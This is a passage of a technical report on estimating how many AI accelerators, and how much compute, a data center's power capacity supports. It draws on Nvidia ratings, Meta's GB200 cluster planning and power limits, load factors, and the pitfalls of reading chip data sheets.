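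The figure for the GB300's IT watts comes from *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*, a set of Nvidia slides by Yang (2025). A cluster of 576 GPUs needs 1.25 megawatts, with 1.1 for eight GPU racks and 0.15 for ten support racks. That is 137.5 kilowatts per GPU rack, close to Lenovo's figure of 135. The slides also list a higher rating of 1.35 megawatts, apparently for short peaks, and Lenovo says a rack can reach 155 kilowatts. An operator who reserved 1.35 megawatts for every cluster would fit 7 percent fewer GPUs into the same power capacity.

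### Conflicting figures for Vera Rubin

Vera Rubin is the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that Nvidia raised the Vera Rubin GPU's TDP from 1,800 to 2,300 watts before launch. Estimates of its watts per accelerator made before the change may therefore be too low.

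Nvidia gives the 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack a TDP of 227 kilowatts at the highest power setting, or 3,153 watts per GPU. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* uses the same rack figure and fits 16 racks, with 1,152 GPUs, into a "5MW power envelope", or 4,340 watts per GPU. Supermicro does not say whether the 5 megawatts include cooling, but they probably do. The racks take 3.63 megawatts, and an IT overhead factor of 1.14 raises that to 4.14. A total of 5 megawatts would then imply a peak PUE of 1.21, which is plausible for racks that accept warm coolant.

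Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* gives a third, much higher figure, a "cabinet TDP" of 330 kilowatts for Vera Rubin NVL72. It also gives 198 kilowatts for an earlier rack type. Lenovo's GB300 rack, which is of that type, has a TDP of only 135 kilowatts but can hold six 33-kilowatt power shelves, for a total of 198. The 330 kilowatts are therefore probably also the most the cabinet can supply. Dividing a site's power by 330 kilowatts per rack instead of 227 would undercount the GPUs by 31 percent.

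The same overview describes an example site with 1,536 racks, 110,592 GPUs, and an IT and mechanical load of 262.8 megawatts, or 2,376 watts per GPU. At 227 kilowatts each, 1,536 Vera Rubin racks would need 349 megawatts before cooling. Nvidia doesn't name the chip in this example. The site may use an older generation, or its operator may run the racks below their maximum power.

### Chips from other makers

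AMD publishes the TDP of its accelerators, but no complete-cluster figures comparable to Nvidia's are available. For servers not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's TDP by 1.74 to account for both server and IT overhead. The AMD estimates in the table use this factor.

The factor is weak because it describes one Nvidia product, the GB200 NVL72. Even among Nvidia's systems, the ratio of IT watts to TDP ranges from 1.55 for the GB300 to 2.03 for the H100. AMD's MI300X usually runs in air-cooled servers of eight, much like the H100's. Using the H100's ratio would raise the MI300X's estimated IT power from about 1,310 to 1,520 watts. The estimate for a site with 100 megawatts of IT power would then fall from about 77,000 MI300Xs to 66,000.

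Google's and Amazon's AI chips mostly connect directly to neighboring chips, while Nvidia's racks send this traffic through nine trays of switches. Direct connections should lower the power overhead per chip, but the number of CPUs per chip also differs, so the total overhead could be higher or lower than Nvidia's.

Applying the factor also requires a chip's TDP, which isn't published for some of these chips. Epoch AI found none for Google's TPU v5p, for example. For such chips, both the overhead and the chip power are uncertain.

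A known chip count gives a better estimate for Trainium2. Epoch AI estimates that the seven New Carlisle buildings operating in October 2025 had 399 megawatts of IT power. Dividing that by the 500,000 or so chips that Amazon reported in Indiana gives about 800 watts of IT power per chip. This result depends on Epoch AI's power figure and assumes the buildings were full. Dividing the 800 watts by 1.74 would put the chip itself at about 460 watts.

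The AI company Anthropic's purchase of TPUs gives a rough lower limit on watts per TPU. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) describes the purchase as more than 1 gigawatt, and Anthropic put the number of chips at up to a million, which implies at least 1,000 watts per TPU. The gigawatt could be IT power or facility power, so the figure is too vague for converting the capacity of a Google site.

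To estimate the power needed by all AI chips sold as of 2025, Epoch AI simply multiplies the rated power of chips from every maker by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and everything else. The result is about 30 gigawatts. For chips in Google's and Amazon's own data centers, its method for individual sites would give a multiplier of 2.09 (1.74 × 1.2), so using 2.5 puts their power 20 percent higher.

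### What changes the overhead

Larger clusters need more network equipment in total, but not always more per GPU. In Yang's slides, support racks use 260 watts per GPU in a 576-GPU cluster and 217 watts per GPU in a 9,216-GPU cluster, because the larger cluster shares some equipment among more GPUs. The number of switches per GPU can also stay constant. An edition of Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* for eight-GPU Rubin servers lists 12 switches for 576 GPUs and 192 for 9,216, which is one for every 48 GPUs in both cases.

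Network power per GPU rises when the cluster outgrows two layers of switches. In a network that lets every GPU send data at full speed at once, two layers need three switch ports for each GPU's link, one facing the GPU and one at each end of the cable between the layers. A third layer adds another cable and two more ports. If power rises in proportion to the number of ports, the H100 cluster's main network would use 135 watts per GPU instead of 81, adding about 4 percent to IT watts per accelerator.

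Faster links have a larger effect. The GB200 rack has one 400-gigabit-per-second network card per GPU for traffic between racks, which matches the link speed in the H100 cluster. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) lists two 800-gigabit links per GPU for Vera Rubin, or four times the bandwidth. Carrying that much data with the H100 cluster's switches would take about 325 watts per GPU. Much of a network's power goes to converting electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia now offers switches that do this beside the switch chip instead of in plug-in modules, and claims that they use a fifth of the energy per byte. At that rate, the faster network would need only 65 watts per GPU, less than the H100's. Sites with the new switches could therefore use over 200 watts less per GPU than sites with plug-in modules.

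Power per GPU also depends on the number of CPUs. Nvidia's earlier GH200 had one Grace CPU for each GPU. Giving the GB200 the same ratio would add 150 watts of IT power per GPU, an increase of about 7 percent.

GPUs of the same generation can need different amounts of power in different servers. Nvidia fits eight of its eight-GPU Rubin servers into a rack that draws about 225 kilowatts, or 3,516 watts per GPU, which is 12 percent more than in the 72-GPU rack. In the Blackwell Ultra generation, the eight-GPU server needs slightly less per GPU than the larger system. An air-cooled DGX B300 server has a TDP of 14.5 kilowatts, or 1,813 watts per GPU, compared with 1,875 in the GB300 rack. Nvidia puts a rack of four such servers at about 56 kilowatts, or 1,750 watts per GPU. The B300 figures are lower even though air cooling needs more fan power, so the server's GPUs probably have a lower TDP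 than those in the GB300. Analysts should not use one chip's figures for the other, despite their similar names.

Liquid cooling lowers server overhead by replacing most of the fans, as in Vertiv's comparison of cooling designs. The GB300 rack sends about 90 percent of its heat to liquid, though Lenovo still fits eight fans in every compute tray. The pumps that circulate coolant through the building, which count as facility power, offset some of the saving. Applying the GB300's server overhead to an air-cooled server would underestimate its IT power.

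Storage uses a small share of the power in Nvidia's designs, but customers' storage needs vary. In the H100 cluster, storage and its switches take 3.4 percent of IT power, so doubling them would raise IT watts per accelerator by about the same percentage. A company that keeps its training data in a separate building on the same site might need much more storage than Nvidia's guide assumes.

Losses inside the racks are harder to separate. In Nvidia's example budget for a 100-megawatt site, facility overhead takes 20 megawatts and "rack losses" take another 10, or an eighth of the remaining 80. If a rack's power rating already includes such losses, counting them again would make the chip count too low. SemiAnalysis's rating of 123.6 kilowatts, for example, already includes losses from power conversion.

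### GPUs, superchips and dies

Nvidia calls the two-GPU GB200 module a "superchip", so the 72 GPUs in a GB200 NVL72 rack make up 36 superchips. But people in the industry often call each GPU a GB200 too. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) lists the GB200 at 1,200 watts per chip, which is the TDP of one GPU. A whole superchip, with two GPUs at 1,200 watts each and a Grace processor at 300, comes to about 2,700 watts.

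Confusing GB200 superchips with GPUs makes a count wrong by a factor of two, because each superchip contains two GPUs. A company's reported 100,000 GB200s need about 209 megawatts of IT power if it is counting GPUs and 419 megawatts if it is counting superchips. An independent estimate of the site's power can usually show which unit the company is using, as it did at Abilene, because few power estimates are off by a factor of two.

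An analyst who starts from power can make the same mistake. At 2,093 watts each, 400 megawatts of IT power support 191,000 GPUs. Multiplying that count by the superchip's data-sheet speed would double the estimate of the site's compute. The watts, the count and the speed all have to refer to the same unit.

Vera Rubin GPU counts can also be confusing because each GPU package contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Nvidia first called the Vera Rubin rack NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it NVL72. Counting dies may also explain Jensen Huang's statement that 10 gigawatts equals 4 to 5 million GPUs. At Supermicro's 4,340 watts per GPU, 10 gigawatts would power about 2.3 million Vera Rubin packages, which contain 4.6 million dies.

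## Rated power, measured power and power limits

The watts-per-accelerator figures for recent chips mostly come from maximum ratings. A site can usually hold more accelerators than those ratings imply, because the components of a server rarely reach their maximum power at the same moment and server ratings include some margin. Operators can also fit more accelerators by setting a power limit that holds each one below its TDP.

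*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) describes a server's rated power as generally the sum of its components' TDPs. Nvidia warns in its documentation that TDP "is not a prediction of observed workload power". An operator can still reserve the full rated power for every server, in which case dividing power capacity by the rating gives the right number of chips, however little power they draw. Low measured power shows that there is room for more chips, but not that the operator has installed them.

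### Measurements on H100 servers

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) analyzes nine training runs on eight-H100 servers, which Nvidia rates at 10.2 kilowatts each. Some measurements came from one server at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and the others came from the cloud company Sustainable Metal Cloud, which had submitted them to a public benchmark. The table shows six of the runs.

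| Model trained | Servers | Average per server | Peak per server | Average ÷ rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B | 1 | 7.79 kW | 8.42 kW | 76% |
| Llama 70B | 8 | 7.73 kW | 8.73 kW | 76% |
| GPT-3 175B | 64 | 7.67 kW | 8.45 kW | 75% |
| Llama 70B | 64 | 5.91 kW | 8.76 kW | 58% |
| ResNet, large batches | 1 | 5.76 kW | 6.48 kW | 56% |
| ResNet, small batches | 1 | 4.60 kW | 5.02 kW | 45% |

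The highest peak in any run was 86 percent of the 10.2-kilowatt rating, and the highest average was 76 percent. The average for Llama 70B on 64 servers was probably low because the run lasted only about two minutes. ResNet is a small image classifier, and its GPUs were busy only 36 percent of the time in the run with small batches.

The Brookhaven server drew 8.4 kilowatts in a stress test that pushed its GPUs and ordinary processors to their maximum, which suggests that about 18 percent of its rated power is margin. The peaks at Sustainable Metal Cloud were slightly higher, but its servers had more memory and different processors. The company also recorded power every two seconds, while Brookhaven recorded it every five minutes and could have missed short peaks.

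*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* measured the power draw of chips in servers with four H100 GPUs. In stress tests, the GPUs averaged 696 of their rated 700 watts and the CPUs 339 of 360, so the chips can draw almost their full rated power. AI work draws less because it doesn't keep every chip fully loaded. When a server answered prompts with Llama 3 70B, its chips' combined draw leveled off at 2.8 to 2.9 kilowatts, about 80 percent of their 3.52-kilowatt rating.

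The study then used its measurements to simulate whole sites. A site with 10 megawatts of rated servers, running a mix of training and fine-tuning jobs, peaked at about 7.3 megawatts even with every server busy. A 1-megawatt inference site peaked at 0.8 megawatts.

These simulations may overstate the room for extra servers at a large training site. The simulated jobs used at most 16 servers each, so their power peaks fell at different times, whereas the thousands of GPUs in a single large training job compute and pause together. The same study cites research on cloud data centers that found about 3 percent spare power in training clusters and 21 percent in inference clusters. *Lit Silicon* (2025) likewise describes training as using nearly all the power that operators set aside for it, though it adds that oversubscription is widespread.

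H100 servers are rated at 1,275 watts per GPU, but their highest measured peak is 1,095 watts. The network, storage and management equipment in Nvidia's reference design adds 144 watts per GPU in both cases. With 100 megawatts of IT power, a data center could therefore support about 70,000 H100s at the rated power or 81,000 at the measured peak. At least one large operator, Meta, budgets close to the measured peak. Ardestani and colleagues give its budget for a rack of 16 H100s as 17.7 kilowatts, or 8.85 kilowatts for every eight GPUs, compared with a measured peak of 8.76 kilowatts.

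### How Meta chose a power limit

Meta's cluster of about 83,000 GB200 GPUs is the most detailed public example. It occupies five buildings with 150 megawatts of IT power. Meta had to plan it 6 to 12 months before the chips became generally available, using projections of their speed and power.

A lower power limit slows each GPU but leaves room for more of them. Ardestani and colleagues express the trade-off in two formulas, where p is the power limit:

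- N(p) = P_total ÷ g(p)
- Cluster throughput = N(p) × f(p)

N(p) is the number of GPUs that fit at power limit p, and P_total is the available IT power. Each GPU runs at speed f(p) and needs g(p) of IT power, including its share of other equipment. Meta looked for the limit that maximizes total throughput. Since P_total is fixed, this is the limit with the highest f(p) ÷ g(p), or performance per watt of IT power.

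The power needed per GPU is:

- g(p) = 0.9 × (p + other rack power per GPU + network power per GPU)

The derating factor of 0.9 lowers the total because the components are unlikely to draw peak power at the same time. The paper prints this formula with a division by 0.9, but multiplies by 0.9 in its text and rack budget. Multiplication must be right, because dividing would raise the power set aside for each GPU.

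Meta's power budget for a rack of 36 GPUs shows how derating works. At 960 watts each, the GPUs take 34.6 kilowatts. Processors, switches, network cards, fans and conversion losses bring the total to 56.0 kilowatts. This total already counts some components below their maximum power, such as solid-state drives at 60 percent. Meta then cuts it by another 12 percent, to 49.2 kilowatts. Without any derating, Meta would have to budget 72.1 kilowatts for the rack, 47 percent more.

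The next table gives Meta's simulated results for large training runs. The GPU counts follow from dividing cluster throughput by speed per GPU.

| Power limit | Speed per GPU | Number of GPUs | Cluster throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W (the TDP) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 W | 95 | 115 | 109 |
| 900 W | 88 | 120 | 106 |

Cutting each GPU's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduces its performance by 5 percent but raises the cluster's throughput by 9 percent. Cutting the limit to 900 watts reduces each GPU's performance by 12 percent and raises the cluster's throughput by only 6 percent.

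Lowering the GPU power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts slows training only a little because much of the work doesn't depend on the limit. GPUs spend part of their time exchanging data, which takes less power than computing. Memory bandwidth is the same at 1,000 watts as at 1,200, but falls by 15 percent at 800. Matrix multiplications also lose little speed unless they do a lot of arithmetic on each byte of data. At lower limits, training slows more, and each extra GPU still needs its own share of processors, switches and network equipment.

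Meta chose 960 watts, or 80 percent of the TDP.

### From 150 megawatts to 83,000 GPUs

Electricity reaches Meta's racks through 60 main switchboards, with three in each hall and four halls in each of the five buildings. A switchboard can carry about 3 megawatts, including power for cooling. Meta used to budget 2.5 megawatts of this for IT equipment, or 150 megawatts across the cluster. For the GB200s, it budgeted 2.7 megawatts and left 0.3 for cooling, which raised the cluster's IT power by 8 percent to 162 megawatts.

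Ardestani and colleagues call this 8 percent "IT oversubscription". At the switchboards, it comes from dividing existing capacity less cautiously, and the total of 2.7 and 0.3 megawatts does not exceed the 3-megawatt rating. Meta does oversubscribe at lower levels, where the panels that feed the racks have a higher combined rating than the switchboard above them. This gives planners more freedom in placing racks, as long as the racks' total budget stays within the switchboard's limit.

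The table below reconstructs how Meta's plan gets from 150 megawatts to a number of GPUs.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power, old budget | 60 × 2.5 MW | 150 MW |
| IT power, new budget | 60 × 2.7 MW | 162 MW |
| After the network between racks | 162 MW × 0.90 | 145.8 MW |
| After a fixed allowance ("region turn-up power") | 145.8 MW − 10 MW | 135.8 MW |
| After support services (10%) and rack cooling (3%) | 135.8 MW × 0.87 | 118.1 MW |
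| Racks of 36 GPUs | 118.1 MW ÷ 49.6 kW | 2,382 |
| GPUs | 2,382 × 36 | about 86,000 |

Support services include storage and the ordinary servers that prepare data. The rack cooling is air-assisted equipment beside the GPU racks, needed because these buildings have no liquid cooling of their own. Meta installed about 83,000 GPUs instead of 86,000 because of other constraints, such as the number of ports on its network switches.

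The paper puts the network's share at 8 to 9 percent of the 150 megawatts, or 12 to 13.5 megawatts, but the totals in its plan add up only if about 16 megawatts are deducted for the network. Counting the switches gives 11.1 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs, or 154 watts per GPU and 12.8 megawatts for the whole cluster, which supports the lower estimate. The main network in Nvidia's H100 design needs 81 watts per GPU, but Meta's network has a third layer of switches and twice the bandwidth per GPU.

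### Stranded power and later adjustments

Some of the power in a data center is stranded, meaning the supply exists but the equipment can't use it. Racks come in large units and have to stand where floor space, cooling and network cables allow, so some switchboards carry more load than others. Switchboards in Meta's cluster had about 160 kilowatts left over on average, but 13 percent had less than 50. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that this imbalance strands 5 to 10 percent of the power.

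Spare power of 160 kilowatts on each of 60 switchboards adds up to 9.6 megawatts, enough for about 5,000 more GPUs if it were all in one place. Meta could move some support servers away from the fullest switchboards, but moving GPU racks would mean re-laying a lot of optical fiber. It also can't easily give the spare power to the GPUs nearby. In a large training job, the fast GPUs wait for the slowest, so the fullest switchboard determines how far Meta can raise the power limit for the whole job.

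After installation, Meta measured the racks under a realistic training load and found that the 960-watt limit had been too cautious, partly because the racks' own power meters read too high. Meta raised the limit to 1,020 watts, which improved performance by 2 to 3 percent with the same number of GPUs and without exceeding the racks' power budget.

Meta also wrote software called Dimmer that adjusts GPU power limits while jobs run. When the load on a switchboard or panel approaches 97 percent of its limit, Dimmer lowers the limits of the GPUs below it. It can wait for a seven-second average because circuit breakers tolerate short overloads. A main switchboard, for example, can carry 20 percent more than its rating for about 45 seconds. Dimmer lets Meta run closer to the supply's limits, which adds roughly another 2 percent to throughput.

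### Comparison with the rated method

Nvidia's ratings give about 2.09 kilowatts of IT power per GB200 GPU, so 150 megawatts should support about 72,000 GPUs. The actual count is 83,000, about 16 percent higher, or 1.81 kilowatts per GPU.

The power limit explains most of the difference. Meta's plan shows room for 74,000 GPUs at the full 1,200 watts, 3 percent more than the rated method predicts. Lowering the limit to 960 watts raised the planned count to 86,000. The larger switchboard budget of 162 megawatts also raised the count, since the same calculation at 960 watts with 150 megawatts gives about 79,000.

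The 16 percent gap is the net result of two larger errors that partly cancel. Epoch AI's multipliers put the GPU rack at 1,836 watts per GPU and add 14 percent for other IT equipment. Meta budgets only 1,378 watts per GPU for the rack, but its 162 megawatts of IT power is 37 percent more than the GPU racks need. An analyst who combined Meta's rack budget with Epoch AI's 14 percent would get 1,571 watts per GPU and predict 95,000 GPUs, 15 percent too many.

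The gap is about the same for facility power. If the switchboards' combined 180-megawatt rating represents the whole facility, Meta needs about 2,170 watts per GPU. The rated method gives about 2,510 watts with a peak PUE of 1.2, Epoch AI's default for the largest cloud companies. The switchboards' rating is also 1.2 times the nominal IT power, so cooling doesn't add to the gap. Any losses before the switchboards would raise Meta's figure slightly.

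Compute grows by less than the number of GPUs, because every GPU runs more slowly at the lower power limit. Meta's plan puts the performance of a GB200 at 2.4 times that of an H100 at 960 watts and 2.5 times at 1,200 watts. The planned 16 percent increase in GPUs, from 74,000 to 86,000, therefore raises throughput by about 11 percent. Counting every GPU at its rated peak would miss this slowdown.

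Meta is only one operator, and its racks are unusual in having one CPU for every GPU. For other GB200 sites, a reasonable range is 1.81 to 2.09 kilowatts per GPU. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power would hold between 48,000 and 55,000 GPUs. The higher count is more likely if the owner is short of power and designed the site for training.

### Power limits on other chips

The benefit of capping power varies by chip and workload. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory, on large matrix multiplications. Raising the limit from 200 to 400 watts brought large gains, but each step between 500 and 700 watts added only about 10 percent.

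Even that can be enough to justify running an H100 at full power. If the steps were 100 watts, lowering the limit from 700 to 600 watts would reduce its speed by about 9 percent. The rated IT power per GPU would drop from 1,419 to 1,319 watts, making room for 8 percent more GPUs, but the cluster's total speed would still fall by about 2 percent. Typical training should slow down less than this benchmark, because it includes work that doesn't depend on the power limit. Still, the example shows why an analyst shouldn't assume that every operator caps its chips. Meta's own plan lists the H100 at its full 700 watts.

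The H100 was slightly faster than the H200 at the same power limit, because the H200's memory uses more of the power and leaves less for computing.

Nvidia now promotes power limits as part of its data center designs. Its "MaxP" setting is the highest power level for a GPU, and "MaxQ" is the level with the best performance per watt. In March 2026 Nvidia said its MaxQ approach allows 30 percent more AI equipment in a data center with a fixed power supply (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A newer system, MaxLPS, also moves unused power between racks as their needs change. Nvidia projects that MaxLPS will allow up to 40 percent more Vera Rubin GPUs on the same power supply.

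In Nvidia's inference tests, MaxLPS lowered the power reserved for a 72-GPU GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kilowatts without reducing throughput. That would allow 39 percent more racks with the same rack power. If the equipment outside the racks still needs 257 watts per GPU, as Epoch AI estimates, the same IT power would support about 32 percent more GPUs. Meta's budget of 98 kilowatts for 72 GPUs lies between Nvidia's two figures, which makes the range plausible.

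Nvidia gives an illustrative figure of 400 Vera Rubin GPUs per megawatt at a PUE of 1.1. That PUE leaves 909 kilowatts for IT equipment, enough for only 288 GPUs at the rack's rated 3,153 watts per GPU, so the claimed gain over the rating is 39 percent. Nvidia's figure equals 2,500 watts of facility power per GPU, far below the 4,340 watts in Supermicro's design. It may also explain the 2,376 watts per GPU at Nvidia's example site.

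Nvidia's figures are for inference, and the company was still testing Vera Rubin when it published them. Training leaves less power unused, so Nvidia suggests that owners who start with training build enough rack positions for the full MaxLPS count but fill fewer of them. They can add racks as the work shifts to inference, without a larger power supply. The number of chips at such a site could rise by a third or more with no change in its announced capacity.

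### Average draw and load factor

Power limits and derating determine how many chips an operator can install. The load factor is the share of its power supply that a site uses over time, which Epoch AI estimates is typically 60 to 80 percent.

Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power from two levels:

- Average power = power when working × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

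These estimates assume that AI servers draw 20 percent of their rated power when idle. They also assume 80 percent utilization in training and, by 2030, 20 percent in inference, where operators need enough servers for the busiest hours. If a working server draws 76 percent of its rating, as in the heaviest H100 runs, average draw is 65 percent of the rating for training and 31 percent for inference.

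The training result fits Epoch AI's range, but the inference result is far below it. Smith and colleagues also expect inference to use about 80 percent of AI server power by 2030. If they are right, 60 to 80 percent would be too high for many future sites. But their inference result is uncertain because it is based on conversations with industry experts. Some of those experts thought that idle power could reach 50 percent of the rating in data centers that keep servers ready to answer quickly, while a hardware architect at a chip company supported 20 percent.

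The load factor depends strongly on demand. In the simulations in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, the 10-megawatt training site averaged 5.9 megawatts with servers in use 80 percent of the time and 3.6 megawatts at 40 percent. The load factor also depends on how much of the supply the operator has filled with servers. The site never drew more than 7.3 megawatts, so a supply of that size would have been enough. With the same servers and workload, the 5.9-megawatt average would then have been a load factor of 81 percent instead of 59 percent.

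A high load factor doesn't always mean more useful computing. GPUs in a large training job pause together, so their combined power draw can drop and recover within a fraction of a second. Newkirk and colleagues estimate swings of about 24 megawatts in 20 milliseconds for a cluster of 80,000 chips. Meta developed software that runs dummy calculations during these pauses to protect the grid and its own equipment. These calculations can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and can't be distinguished from training in electricity meter readings.

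Nvidia's example budget for a 100-megawatt site subtracts 10 megawatts for time lost to failures, restarts and saving progress. Lost time reduces the useful work a site does but not the number of chips installed, so an analyst counting installed accelerators should not make this deduction.

Confusing average draw with capacity leads analysts to undercount GPUs or overstate energy use. Meta doesn't give a load factor for its 150-megawatt cluster, so the table below uses Epoch AI's range. The GPU column shows the count an analyst would get by mistaking the average draw for capacity and dividing it by 1.81 kilowatts. The last column shows the error from assuming that the cluster draws its full 150 megawatts all year, or 1,314 gigawatt-hours.

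| Load factor | Average draw | GPUs if read as capacity | Actual energy per year | Energy overestimate if capacity is read as average draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90 MW | 50,000 | 788 GWh | 67% |
| 70% | 105 MW | 58,000 | 920 GWh | 43% |
| 80% | 120 MW | 66,000 | 1,051 GWh | 25% |

Treating a data center's average power draw as its capacity would miss 20 to 40 percent of the GPUs. Even a meter reading taken during a training run can give too low a count if it is divided by the servers' rated power. For example, if H100 servers draw a total of 73 megawatts at the typical 7.3 kilowatts each, there are 10,000 servers containing 80,000 GPUs. Dividing the total by the rated 10.2 kilowatts per server would give only 57,000 GPUs.

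Utilities have to make the reverse estimate, from a site's rated load to its actual power use. An employee of a Virginia utility told Newkirk and colleagues that the biggest problem with AI sites was not knowing how much power one would actually use when its owner claimed 100 megawatts of rated IT load.

National totals also depend on which type of capacity is counted. Smith and colleagues expect US data centers to use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 74 gigawatts. They estimate that sites use about half of the grid connection they request, because of spare capacity and maintenance, which implies 148 gigawatts of connections. Using Epoch AI's figure of 60 to 80 percent instead would give 93 to 123 gigawatts.

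Energy use can also change without any change in equipment. In one scenario, inference servers are busier and draw more power when idle, which raises total energy use in 2030 to 782 terawatt-hours. An analyst who applied the same load factor to this total and the baseline total would infer 20 percent more capacity in this scenario, although the installed servers are identical.

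## From accelerators to FLOP/s: performance per watt

The last step of the conversion is to multiply the number of accelerators by the speed of each. Chip makers publish that speed, but misreading a data sheet can easily cause an error of a factor of two or four. Speed per watt also varies with the age and maker of the chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, a megawatt of IT power supports nearly three times as much compute at some of the newest large sites as at some older ones.

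### Reading a data sheet

Each number in a calculation can take up 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit floating-point rate because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs use that format. Inference is more likely to use 4 bits.

Nvidia's specifications imply the following dense rates per GPU, in units of 10^15 FLOP/s.

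| Format | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.99 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit | no figure | 10 | 15 | 35 |

Comparisons between chips depend on the number format. The GB300 is 50 percent faster than the GB200 in 4-bit arithmetic but no faster in 8-bit. Vera Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 in 8-bit arithmetic but only 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit.

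Even an "8-bit" rating can refer to either whole numbers (integers) or floating-point numbers, which chips handle separately. A GB200 rack has the same rating for both. For a GB300 rack, Nvidia lists 720 × 10^15 operations per second for 8-bit floating-point numbers but only 24 × 10^15 for 8-bit integers. An analyst who used the integer figure would underestimate a GB300 site's compute by a factor of 30.

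Sparsity causes a more common error, because Nvidia's data sheets treat it inconsistently. The 8-bit rate that Nvidia lists for a GB200 rack, 720 × 10^15 FLOP/s, assumes sparsity, so an analyst has to halve it to get the dense rate. The rate that Nvidia lists for a Vera Rubin rack, 1,260 × 10^15 FLOP/s, is already dense. Comparing the listed rates makes the Vera Rubin rack look 1.75 times as fast as the GB200 rack, but the ratio of their dense rates is 3.5, which SemiAnalysis also reports. Halving the Vera Rubin rate too would halve the estimated compute of a site that uses those racks.

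Halving a sparse figure doesn't always give the dense one. For the Vera Rubin rack, Nvidia gives 4-bit rates of 3,600 × 10^15 FLOP/s sparse, for inference, and 2,520 × 10^15 FLOP/s dense, for training. The sparse rate is only 1.43 times the dense rate, so halving it would underestimate the dense rate.

Data sheets also differ in whether their figures are for a rack, a superchip or a single GPU. Nvidia's GB200 page lists figures for the 72-GPU rack and the two-GPU superchip, but not for a single GPU. The superchip's 8-bit figure is 20 × 10^15 FLOP/s with sparsity. Halving it for the two GPUs and again for sparsity gives a dense speed of 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU, so using the listed figure for one GPU would overstate its dense speed fourfold.

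### IT watts per H100-equivalent

Dividing an accelerator's IT watts by its H100e gives the IT power per unit of compute. The table below uses each chip's rated IT watts, including its share of server and network power. The Vera Rubin power figure is an estimate at the chip's highest power setting.

| Accelerator | H100e each | IT watts each | IT watts per H100e | H100e per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
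| H100 | 1 | 1,419 W | 1,419 W | 700 |
| GB200 | 2.53 | 2,090 W | 830 W | 1,210 |
| GB300 | 2.53 | 2,170 W | 860 W | 1,160 |
| Vera Rubin | 8.84 | 3,590 W | 410 W | 2,460 |

The GB300 delivers slightly less 8-bit compute per IT watt than the GB200, which it replaced, because it uses more power for the same 8-bit speed. In 4-bit arithmetic, it delivers about 44 percent more compute per IT watt than the GB200. Vera Rubin delivers twice the GB200's 8-bit compute per IT watt, but about 7 percent less in 16-bit arithmetic.

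Operators can get by with less power per H100e than these ratings imply. Meta's GB200 cluster has 1.81 kilowatts of IT power per GPU, or about 720 watts per H100e. But Meta achieves this partly by capping the GPUs' power, which keeps them from reaching their rated peak in heavy arithmetic.

For a 100-megawatt Vera Rubin site, Nvidia lists 40,000 GPUs and 700 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 8-bit format, or about 354,000 H100e. That is only 283 watts per H100e, apparently including cooling. The FLOP/s total is 40,000 times the full rate of one GPU, but the design relies on MaxLPS to share power between racks, so the site could not run every GPU at its highest power setting at once. At the rack's full rating and a PUE of 1.1, the same supply would run about 28,800 GPUs, or 504 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Both numbers are defensible, but the larger one describes installed peak compute that the power supply could not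 sustain.

Comparisons between makers also need a common number format. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list 16-bit speeds and TDPs for chips from several makers. By those figures, AMD's MI300X delivers 1.74 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt of TDP and the H100 delivers 1.41 × 10^12. With the estimated 1,310 to 1,520 watts of IT power per chip, the MI300X delivers 0.86 to 1.00 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt of IT power, compared with about 0.70 × 10^12 for the H100. The MI300X therefore still leads, but the size of its lead depends on an overhead that nobody has published.

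### A check against training speed

In Meta's planning figures, the GB200's gain in training throughput over the H100 at the same data-center power is close to its gain in rated speed per watt. Ardestani and colleagues compared the clusters Meta could fit into a 150-megawatt data center, which had room for 108,000 H100s or for 86,000 GB200s limited to 960 watts each. Each GB200 would train 2.4 times as fast as an H100, so the GB200s would deliver 1.9 times the total throughput. Without the power limit, GB200s would deliver 1.7 times the throughput, which is also the ratio of IT watts per H100e in the table above.

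Meta budgeted 8 percent more IT power for the GB200s than for the H100s, so the match is less exact than it looks. Per watt of budgeted power, the gain is about 1.8 times with the limit and 1.6 times without it, and the rated ratio of 1.7 falls between them. Peak 8-bit speed therefore predicts relative training speed well for these two chips. But both chips come from the same maker, and Meta projected the GB200's speed before it had the hardware.

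### How fast chips are improving

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* says that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year, or doubles about every two years. This seems to be the most recent general estimate, but the evidence behind it is older. The same rate appears in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which compared leading GPUs and TPUs in 16-bit format. Epoch AI published it before knowing how much power Nvidia's Blackwell chips would use.

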